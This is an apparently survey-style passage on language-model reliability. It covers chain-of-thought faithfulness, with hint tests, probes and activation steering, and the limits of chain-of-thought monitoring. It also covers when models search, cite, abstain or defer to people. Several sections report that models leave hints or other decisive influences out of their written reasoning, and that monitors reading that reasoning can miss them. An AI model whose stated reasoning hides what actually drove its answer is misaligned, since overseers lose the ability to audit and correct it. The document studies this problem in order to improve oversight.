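A chain of thought also may not show how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information flows from the prompt to the answer through the written steps, with no shortcut around them. Researchers test for shortcuts by planting hints, editing the reasoning, and trying to read the answer from the model's activations before the reasoning starts.

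Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in such cases about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

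*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint in 10,276 cases where a model had switched its answer. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Source of the hinted answer | Cases | Hint acknowledged, Sonnet's verdict | Hint acknowledged, second method |
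|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's key | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Sonnet classified the models as acknowledging the hint in 70% of cases overall, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Acknowledgment rates had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgment.

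Any single rate quoted from the table could mislead. The two methods differ by 43 points on the professor hint, probably because the phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while the Sonnet method checks whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. Some answers may also have switched by chance, which would matter most for the hint about an earlier answer. That hint changed only 11% of answers, so its low score may be partly noise.

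Many users see only the final answer, which reveals even less than the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words in the reasoning and the final answer separately. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55% of cases, in both in 32%, and in neither in 12%. The word lists were crude (they included "consistent" and "source"), and long reasoning is more likely to contain such a word by accident, but accident is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

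If the written steps produce the answer, removing them should often change it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) took questions that five small models had answered correctly and replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. When they substituted misleading reasoning, answers changed more often, and on one task every model changed more than half of its answers. A model can therefore follow reasoning that it doesn't need, so a changed answer after an edit doesn't prove that the original reasoning was necessary. Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, which makes its response harder to interpret.

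**Answers fixed in advance.** Cox and colleagues also trained probes to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning began. The table averages their results over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Judging social behavior | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
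| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 72% | 82% | 0.91 |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.75 |

On the first two tasks, the models had practically settled on an answer before writing any reasoning, and the reasoning didn't make them more accurate. The probe predicted answers least well on logical deduction, where reasoning helped. Cox and colleagues conclude that answers are easier to predict where reasoning is less useful. The sports task fits this less well, because reasoning helped there about as much as in logical deduction but the answers were still fairly predictable. The models may have initially leaned toward an answer that the reasoning usually confirmed and sometimes corrected.

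Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe had found a cause of the answer by pushing the activations towards the opposite answer as the model wrote. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions. The reasoning then went wrong in two main ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". At other times it gave true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which is the same error as in the stroke claim. An auditor who didn't know about the tampering could still catch the invented premise by checking it against a source, and the bad conclusion by checking the inference.

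All five models are small, and none was trained to reason at length. Cox and colleagues also tried steering a reasoning model, but this changed few of its answers, so the results may not apply to current systems.

### The argument against treating reasoning as explanation

The best-known case against relying on such text comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a paper they first released in 2025. They start from a definition. An explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It doesn't have to record every internal calculation. From this they derive four requirements:

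- **Causal relevance:** changing a step should be able to change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer must result from the stated reasoning, not from some other motive.
- **Completeness:** the text must disclose every critical factor.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning must meet appropriate standards, such as those of logic.

Soundness is an odd requirement because a model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately would fail it, even though an auditor would want that report. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reason incorrectly, but they still list all four requirements as jointly necessary.

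Strong evidence supports the next premise, that current models often break these requirements. Besides the hint experiments, there is the case of a model that calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations showed that it added 36 and 59 by combining arithmetic with something like a lookup table of approximate sums. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying digits, as taught in school.

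They then argue that the problem will probably persist because of how models are built. A model computes many things in parallel, while text presents one step after another. It may also have several internal routes to the same answer, so removing one written step may not change the answer. This premise is less secure, because much of the evidence comes from small models, and a short summary can leave out parallel detail and still identify the main cause, as their own definition allows. Training also seems to matter. In one earlier test, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same reasoning training, did so 7% of the time.

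Their last premise is that people rely on this text anyway. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, a method or safety argument depended on the text reflecting the model's real computation. The proportion was higher among medical papers (14 of 35). Practice may have changed since.

They conclude that a chain of thought is not enough by itself to explain an answer, and that anyone who uses it as an explanation should test it first. This conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about architecture. It requires only that explanations sometimes omit a decisive factor and that readers can't tell which ones do.

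Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful, when any readable account has to leave something out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests, and allowing more computation made models mention the hint much more often. This is a fair criticism of any headline rate of unfaithfulness, but for an auditor, omitting a hint that changed the answer is a serious gap whether the explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete.

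### When a model can't answer without reasoning

A different reply is that the text can be useful without being a complete explanation. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than the model's account of itself. If a problem is too hard to solve without the scratchpad, the model has to put some of the necessary work there, where people can read it. Emmons and colleagues (2025) similarly argued that most of the known failures came from tasks on which the model didn't need to write anything down. Cox and colleagues' results on logical deduction also support this view.

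Extra text can improve a model's answers for reasons unrelated to what the text means. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after training with meaningless filler such as dots, apparently because the additional tokens let them do more computation. Better answers after written reasoning therefore do not prove that the model used the steps as written.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a more direct limit. They gave models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families hard problems, including the diagnosis of thyroid disease from patient records. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it. Then they compared how often the model was right with and without one detail, such as the patient's sex. If *p*₁ is the rate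 with the detail and *p*₀ the rate without it, the detail must have influenced at least this share of the right answers:

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If a model was right in 50% of runs with the detail and 40% without it, *R* would be 20%. On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers that needed reasoning, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

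Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need to write down one part of a problem but not another. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values step by step in writing, but account for the patient's sex in a single internal step. They expect, but have not yet tested, that the written reasoning is reliable only for factors that take many steps to process. Similarly, a model reviewing the literature could write out its reasoning about two trials without mentioning a prior belief about the drug that influenced its conclusion.

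*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that reasoning may be too difficult for the reader to judge even when it matches the model's activations. In the paper's security experiment, a panel of language models failed as a monitor despite having the reference answer.

### What this means for an audit

An auditor can check a claim without knowing how the model arrived at it. The claim "The drug lowered blood pressure in an eight-week trial" is supported if source A reports that result, even if the model remembered it from elsewhere. The auditor can also reject the inference from lower blood pressure to fewer strokes, whether or not the model actually used it to reach its answer. These checks are usually enough to decide whether to trust a single finished report.

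A model's explanation isn't enough to work out why the model made an error or where it will make the next one. In the earlier example, the model may have learned the stroke claim from advertisements and only then justified it from sources A and B. A reviewer who believed the justification would conclude that the model misreads associations as causes, and might add an instruction about causation. The model could still repeat advertising claims about other drugs. Correcting the datastore might not help either. If a journal retracts a paper and the system removes it, a model that was answering from memory can give the same answer and cite something else.

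An auditor can test whether a cited passage explains an answer by changing the evidence in a copy of the datastore and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same when every relevant passage contradicts it, the citation doesn't explain it. This requires generating one extra answer per claim, so it is practical for a sample. Abbas and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, comparing the model's token probabilities with and without the documents, but at most 45% of its flags were correct. It mostly detected what the model had already learned rather than what it had used to answer.

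The equivalent test for a suspected influence on a model's reasoning is to compare many runs with and without the detail, as Bürger and colleagues did. This can show that a patient's sex affects a model's diagnoses in general, but not whether it affected a particular patient's diagnosis.

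## When should a model look something up before it answers?

Looking something up can correct a wrong answer, but it takes time and money and sometimes makes a right answer wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a draft answer is wrong, *L* the loss from releasing a wrong answer, and *c* the time and money spent looking, measured in the same units as *L*. As before, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *h* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

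If the model releases its draft unchecked, the expected loss is *Lp*. If it searches first, the expected loss is *L*[*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*h*] + *c*. The model should therefore look something up when

*L*[*pr* − (1 − *p*)*h*] > *c*

Suppose *r* = 0.7, *h* = 0.02, *L* = 50 and *c* = 1, so one error counts as much as 50 searches.

| Chance that the draft is wrong | Expected benefit of looking | Cost | Decision |
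|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 × (0.2 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.02) = 6.2 | 1 | Look it up |
| 2% | 50 × (0.02 × 0.7 − 0.98 × 0.02) = −0.28 | 1 | Don't look it up |

At a 2% error rate, searching would do more harm than good even if it were free, because there are few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. With these values, searching breaks even at an error rate of about 5.6%.

The confidence signals described earlier can supply an estimate of *p*, but they affect the decision only if they move *p* across the break-even point. When Gemma 3 27B judged its own trivia answers, about 84% of the flagged answers and 18% of the unflagged ones were wrong. Both figures are far above the break-even point of 5.6%, so the model should look up every answer, flagged or not. If an error were weighted only five times as heavily as a search, the break-even point would be about 31%, and the model should look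 up only the flagged answers.

The rule also depends on what counts as an error. In a cited report, a true claim with no source is also an error, so *p* should be the chance that the claim is unsupported, and *r* and *h* should measure changes in support.

### How much does searching help?

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, propose a similar rule, under which a model uses a tool only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. They had seven models describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs, once without web search, once with a required search and once with the model choosing whether to search. A language model scored the factual accuracy of each description from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for four of the models.

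| Model | No search | Always search | Model decides (share searched) | Better choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |

For GPT-5.5, searching improved some descriptions and made others worse, and the two effects almost canceled out. The last column takes the higher of the two scores for each entity, so no model could reach that score without knowing the results in advance. Noise also inflates it, since the higher of two noisy scores tends to beat the average even when searching has no effect.

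GPT-OSS-120B improved on 154 of the 350 entities where its unaided description was poor or middling, but got worse on 48 of the 150 where it was good. That is a harm rate of 32%, compared with the 2% assumed above. The 32% includes even drops from just above 0.9 to just below it.

*p* seems the easiest quantity in the rule to estimate. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations of six open models. For most of the models, the classifiers predicted whether the model needed help more accurately than its own statements did. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) takes a similar approach with an even simpler classifier. Predicting whether a search would improve the answer was much harder, because that also depends on what the search returns.

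### Early triggers

The simplest policy is to search once for every question, using the question itself as the query. This requires no estimate of *p*, but one search may not be enough. In *CIVI* (2026), a test of ten models on civic information, models that could search repeatedly scored on average 10.0 points higher than when they answered from memory and 9.1 points higher than with a single retrieval, so a single retrieval added less than a point. Some early systems instead searched at fixed intervals, such as every sentence or every 16 tokens, whether or not the model needed help.

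*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) introduced FLARE, a method that searches when the model's token probabilities are low. The model drafts its next sentence without new documents. If every token has a probability of at least a chosen threshold, *θ*, the sentence stays. Otherwise the software searches, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. Setting *θ* to 0 turns searching off, and setting it to 1 triggers a search for every sentence.

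The model can also use its draft as the search query, but a mistake in the draft may lead to irrelevant results. If the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, a search for that sentence may return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore deletes the low-probability words from the query, or has a model turn them into a question such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

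Later triggers use other measures of uncertainty. In *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025), always searching gave an F1 score of 0.552, while a trigger based on how much sampled answers overlapped gave 0.524 with roughly half the searches. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) similarly found that a stricter threshold reduced searches with little loss of accuracy. These triggers save money, but they miss errors the model makes confidently, as do the uncertainty signals they use.

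Self-RAG, from Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trains the model to request and grade evidence itself. The model learns four kinds of special token, which it writes alongside its ordinary text:

- whether to retrieve documents;
- whether a retrieved passage is relevant;
- whether the passage fully, partly or not at all supports the sentence;
- how useful the response is, from 1 to 5.

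Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each kind of token, then trained a smaller model on those labels. The smaller model inserted the tokens into a large set of example answers, and the final model learned to predict them like any other text. When the final model triggers a search, it writes a candidate sentence for each passage. The software ranks the candidates by probability and grades, then keeps the best. An operator can make the model search more or less often by changing the probability at which a retrieval token triggers a search.

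Because Self-RAG grades support one passage at a time, it has the same problem with joint conclusions as the checkers described earlier.

Corrective RAG adds a way to handle poor search results. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, an evaluator grades each document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. If none is correct, the system searches the web instead. If some are correct, it removes irrelevant sentences from them before the model answers.

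### Learning when to search

Developers now often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches and training favors those that earn a high reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not penalize unnecessary searches. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent this way. By the fiftieth training step, it searched on almost every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence.

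A fixed penalty for each search didn't solve the problem. The agent stopped making searches it needed and became less accurate than the agent without a penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. The right amount of searching also changed during training, because the share of questions the model could answer from memory rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Tang and colleagues' method adjusts the penalty for searching to what the model currently knows. During training, the model attempts each question several times with search and several times without. If enough of the attempts without search succeed, the method penalizes every search on that question. If only the attempts with search succeed, it penalizes searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and only after accuracy has stopped improving, so the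 model can't gain by guessing instead of searching.

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model by rewarding individual steps. The researchers ask the model each search query as an ordinary question and count the search as unnecessary if the model gives the same answer from memory. A second model checks the steps written without a search and records a missed search whenever one is wrong. After training, 2.3% of searches were unnecessary, compared with over 27% in earlier systems. At best, 29.0% of the steps written without a search were wrong and so counted as missed searches.

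On seven sets of questions, Tang and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5 7B answered 48.7% correctly with an average of 0.97 searches. The *HiPRAG* method used more than twice as many searches, 2.19 on average, and was about one point more accurate, at 49.8%.

Both methods treat a search as wasted if the model could have answered correctly without it. That is reasonable for trivia questions, but a literature review needs sources even for facts the model remembers correctly. Training a model to skip those searches could make it less likely to have evidence for its true claims.

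### Searching too little

Even strong agents often fail to check facts that the user hasn't mentioned. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested this with recent deaths and departures from office. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026, after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs. In one test, the user asked whether he was alive. In another, the user, without mentioning Hoare, asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book on programming languages. An agent failed the second test if it recommended Hoare.

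Agents using their providers' own search tools and high reasoning effort typically did much worse on requests that didn't mention a death than on direct questions about it (median gap of 27.5 points). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.5% on the direct questions but 69.0% on the other requests, while GPT-5.4 fell only from 100% to 92.0%. The median gap was smaller, at 15.0 points, for people who had left office, perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change.

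To see why agents failed, Phukan and colleagues gave them all the same search tool, which logged every query. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least three-quarters of the failures on requests involving a death included no search that could have revealed the death. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 didn't search on 68% of these requests, but it was right on 79% of those where it searched at least twice. Higher effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 35.5% to 94.5%, mostly by making it search.

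Phukan and colleagues chose difficult requests for these figures, keeping a request only if the model, without search, recommended the unavailable person in all three attempts. The failure rate on ordinary requests would be much lower, since most people a model recommends are alive.

The experiment also exposes a gap in triggers based on token probabilities. An answer can recommend Hoare without stating that he is alive, so there is no doubtful word to trigger a search and no explicit claim to check. An agent would first have to list the assumptions behind its answer. Phukan and colleagues suggest checking those that are most likely to be out of date (*p* in the look-up rule) and matter most to the answer (*L*). A death is unlikely in any given month, but it makes the recommendation useless.

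A question's wording can also affect whether a model searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested commercial models on questions about well-known facts and about news from after their training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the questions about well-known facts. They did worse on news questions without a cue such as "recent" or a year, so part of their apparent judgment was a response to wording. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it was right in 38 of the 39 cases where it did. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Mistral's instructions discouraged unnecessary searches and GPT-5 mini didn't receive the same instructions due to a software error.

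### Searching too much

Searching can also make a model more likely to answer a question that has no answer, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on a balanced set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the models declined to answer the unanswerable ones, or pointed out the problem, in 47.7% of responses with search, down from 54.7% without it.

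Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3 3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. The harm from searching therefore looks modest for most models, while the gain on answerable questions is large.

One cause may be that documents rarely indicate that a question has no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions did so. Six models recognized that a question was unanswerable at least 89% of the time when all the retrieved documents indicated it, and at most 20% of the time when none did. Some of this difference could come from the questions themselves, since an obviously false premise is more likely to have a page correcting it.

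Adding ten artificial documents of this kind for each question improved results by only 3.6 points on average, possibly because the search often didn't rank them highly. Instructing models to consider whether a question was answerable, or giving them examples, improved results by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points.

More searching can also make citations less accurate, as Onweller and colleagues found in an experiment. For OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy peaked at about seven searches. An agent therefore needs a way to decide when to stop searching as well as when to start.

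### A rule that blocks unsupported answers

A separate program can inspect a model's answer and require evidence before accepting it, so the decision to check isn't left to the model. Bronder (2026) tested such a rule on small artificial tasks in *Why Didn't It Check?* Each task presented a table of five candidates and asked which one, if any, was the only one to meet certain conditions. The table left out one value that could change the answer. The instructions defined a missing value as unknown, not false, and forbade guessing. They also gave the value's exact location and allowed one call to look it up.

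Qwen3-32B usually looked up the missing value, but in 33 of 512 responses (6.4%), it presented a candidate as established without doing so. In one case, it reasoned that the value could matter, then ruled out the candidate whose value was missing because nothing confirmed that it qualified. Of the 31 prompts that produced an error, 29 did so in only one of two attempts, so the errors weren't tied to particular prompts.

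Bronder's program detected the errors without knowing the right answer. It tried every possible value in the blank, and if different values led to different answers, it classified any established answer as unsupported. Bronder then restored each of the 33 conversations to the point just after the error and continued it in three ways. The tool's replies had the same format and length and differed by one character.

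| Tool's reply | Result |
|---|---|
| A value that ruled out the claim | Qwen withdrew 33 of 33 claims |
| A value that supported the claim | Qwen kept 33 of 33 claims |
| A reply containing no value | Qwen corrected 0 of 33 claims |

Qwen corrected every error when it got new evidence and none when it only got another turn. Bronder also changed which character stood for which value from prompt to prompt, so Qwen couldn't have succeeded just by withdrawing its claim whenever a certain character appeared.

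In a separate test, the program automatically requested the missing value whenever it found an unsupported answer. Qwen looked up the value in 41 of the 64 tasks that required it, correctly left two unresolved, and gave unsupported answers to the other 21. Ten of those answers were wrong and 11 were right by luck. The extra look-ups corrected all 10 wrong answers and left the 11 lucky ones unchanged. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and supported answers from 43 to 64. A checker that looked only for false answers would have missed the 11 lucky guesses.

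Gemma 4 31B made the call in all 512 of its responses and never gave an unsupported answer. There were no errors to repair, so its repair rate is unknown. Bronder ran the model with settings recommended for Qwen, which may have affected the result, and didn't test whether the model also makes the call when it already has enough information.

These tests used two kinds of synthetic task and one fixed set-up for each model. Even within the Qwen set-up, the share of unsupported answers ranged from about 5% to 33% across experiments. The evidence was always available and correct, and the program had exact information about which value was missing and what it could be. A literature search guarantees none of these conditions. Under them, the observed repair rate was 100% and the harm rate was zero, so a search is worthwhile whenever *pL* exceeds *c*.

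The results also don't show how often the rule would trigger needlessly. Qwen's answers stayed right on another 32 tasks that already contained enough information, but Bronder deliberately supplied redundant evidence in 30 of them. All the corrections went from an established answer to "not established", and Bronder didn't test whether Qwen would adopt a positive answer when new evidence justified one.

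A literature-review system can't list every unknown fact, but it could apply a cruder rule, such as blocking any claim that a treatment prevents a disease unless the answer cites a study that gave people the treatment and counted cases of the disease. That rule would block the stroke claim even if the model were certain of it.

### When the search doesn't settle the question

A search corrects an answer only if it finds the right source, the model opens it, the relevant passage reaches the model, and the model uses it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested these steps with two agents, running on Qwen3.5 35B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B. Showing 20 results per search instead of five increased the share of right documents found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy hardly changed. When the researchers placed the right page at the top of the first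 results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs.

Putting the decisive passage in the agent's instructions worked much better. Compared with an uninformative passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen and 22.4 for Nemotron. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron still kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer. The test used only about 25 questions per agent, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the results suggest that a better ranking alone may do little to raise the repair rate.

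If an answer depends on two facts and a model has found only one, it should usually decline to answer. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) trains models to do this by adding evidence in stages and rewarding an answer only once there is enough. Without such training, partial evidence can mislead a model more than a page with nothing relevant. In *CLADE* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer 83.8% of the time when a page had no information on the question, but only 55.3% of the time when the page gave a broader category than the question asked for. For example, a page might mention bacterial pneumonia without naming the bacterium, and models would then pick one.

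A correct answer can hide the fact that the retrieved text doesn't support it. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models gave the right answer for 35% to 62% of questions even when the retrieved text was insufficient, mostly because they had learned the answers in training.

**Outdated evidence.** A datastore can't contain a trial published after its last update, and it may contain one that a journal has since retracted. Xie and colleagues found that replacing a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. But they didn't choose questions whose answers had changed, so this result offers little reassurance for medicine. The system should record the date of the datastore's last update and check important sources for later corrections.

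**Contradictory evidence.** Models tend to answer too readily when their sources conflict, according to a benchmark described in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026). Fact-checking systems have similar trouble. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) mentions a competition in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models that were told to decline when the evidence was inadequate. This worked well when the answer was missing, but not when one passage's right answer had been replaced with a plausible wrong one and the other four passages didn't contain the answer. The altered passage does support the wrong answer. To detect the error, a model needs prior knowledge or another source, preferably one that doesn't rely on the same data.

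For the drug example, the model needs a trial with strokes as the outcome. A suitable query would be:

```
("[drug name]" OR "[other names for the drug]")
AND (stroke OR "cerebrovascular event" OR "cerebrovascular accident")
AND ("randomized controlled trial" OR "randomised controlled trial")
```

The query leaves out "prevents" because including it could turn up more pages that repeat the claim. It includes other terms for strokes because a paper may use them in its results. The model should then open each trial and check that the researchers randomly assigned people to take the drug or a comparison treatment, followed both groups long enough, and counted the strokes in each.

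| Search result | Justified answer |
|---|---|
| A sound five-year trial with clearly fewer strokes in the drug group | The drug reduced strokes in this trial. |
| A sound five-year trial with no clear difference | This trial did not establish that the drug reduces strokes. |
| A trial that counted strokes and heart attacks together | The trial reports a combined result, so the effect on strokes alone is unknown. |
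| Sound trials with conflicting results | The trials disagree, and the answer should describe both results. |
| No relevant trial | This search found no trial that tested whether the drug prevents strokes. |

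## When should a model ask a person, and do people catch its errors?

Agents often fail to ask for help when they need it, and people who review a model's answers miss many errors. Reviewers do better when they read the relevant passages than when they read the model's argument for its answer.

A model can ask a person for a fact, for a clearer question or for a verdict on its draft.

| Request | In the drug example | What the person contributes |
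|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | "Do you know of a trial that gave people this drug and counted strokes?" | Evidence that the search didn't find |
| A clearer question | "Do you mean first strokes only, or repeat strokes too?" | What the user meant, which no document can settle |
| A verdict on a draft | "Do these two studies justify this conclusion?" | A judgment about evidence the model already has |

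Asking an expert for a fact can work better than handing them the whole decision. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a model has one piece of information, an expert has another, and the right answer depends on both. Either alone is right half the time, so accuracy stays at 50% however they divide the questions. If the expert gives the model the missing fact, accuracy rises.

### Rules for handing over a question

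The simplest form of deferral uses a confidence threshold. The system releases an answer if the model's confidence is above, say, 80%, and otherwise passes the question to a person. This rule ignores how accurate the person is. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about a rare disease and the available doctor has a 50% chance, deferring makes a correct answer less likely.

Learning to defer takes both into account. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard version. Let *x* be the question, *y* the right answer and *m* the expert's answer. The system should defer when

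*P*(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max*ₖ* *P*(*y* = *k* | *x*)

The left side is the chance that the expert is right, and the right side is the chance that the model's best answer is right. To learn this rule, the model needs training examples that include the expert's own answers. It also gets an extra option, "defer", alongside the possible answers. For each example, training minimizes

−log *p*(*y*) − **1**[*m* = *y*] log *p*(defer)

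where **1**[*m* = *y*] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always raises the probability of the right answer, but it raises the probability of deferring only on questions that the expert got right.

This rule counts errors but not the expert's time. Under the cost rule from the previous section, deferring is worth it only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than *c*/*L*. If one error costs as much as 20 consultations, the expert must be more than five percentage points more accurate. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes extensions that choose among several experts with different strengths. But the standard method assumes a fixed list of possible answers and a large record of the expert's past decisions, and a team reviewing the literature on a new drug is unlikely to have either.

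Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose people have checked 999 earlier drafts, and the system should release a wrong answer on at most 5% of questions. The software lowers the confidence threshold as far as it can while keeping to

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Here *n* is the number of checked drafts, *k* is the number of wrong ones that the threshold would release, and *α* is the limit. With 999 drafts and a 5% limit, *k* can be at most 49. A new draft then has at most a 5% chance of being both wrong and released. This holds even if the model's confidence scores are badly calibrated, although poor scores make the system defer more often.

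The 5% limit is a share of all drafts, including those sent to a person. If the system releases 200 of 1,000 drafts and 50 of those are wrong, it has kept to the limit, even though a quarter of the released answers are wrong. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of drafts that people might have checked. It also assumes that new questions resemble the checked ones, as if all came from one pool in random order. A new medical topic or an updated model can break that assumption. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after a draft reaches a person, who may also get it wrong.

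### Delegating to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models delegate the questions they would get wrong. Each of 17 models first answered a set of questions alone. It then played a game in which it could answer each question or delegate it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right answers as possible as a team. An invented record of earlier questions let the model judge how good the teammate was.

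A model that knew its limits would mostly delegate the questions it had answered wrongly on its own. Ackerman adjusted for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's subject and length, and found that the correlation between delegating a question and having answered it wrongly never exceeded 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record. A lack of self-knowledge can't explain this, because delegating everything to a perfect teammate is the best strategy however well a model knows its own abilities. Ackerman suggests that the models' later training may have made them reluctant to delegate.

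*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, found that 8 of 11 models gained more accuracy from delegating to a teammate than chance would explain on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual questions. Grok 3 delegated too much and GPT-4.1 too little. Changing the threshold for delegating could correct either problem, but it would not make the models better at picking out the questions they would get wrong. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

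### Do agents ask at the right time?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took programming and database tasks that models could usually solve and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. A task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick", or include two conflicting requirements. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who gave the missing information only when asked about one of these gaps. A task counted as solved if at least one of the agent's three attempts succeeded.

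| Model | Tasks | Solved with all the information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
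| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
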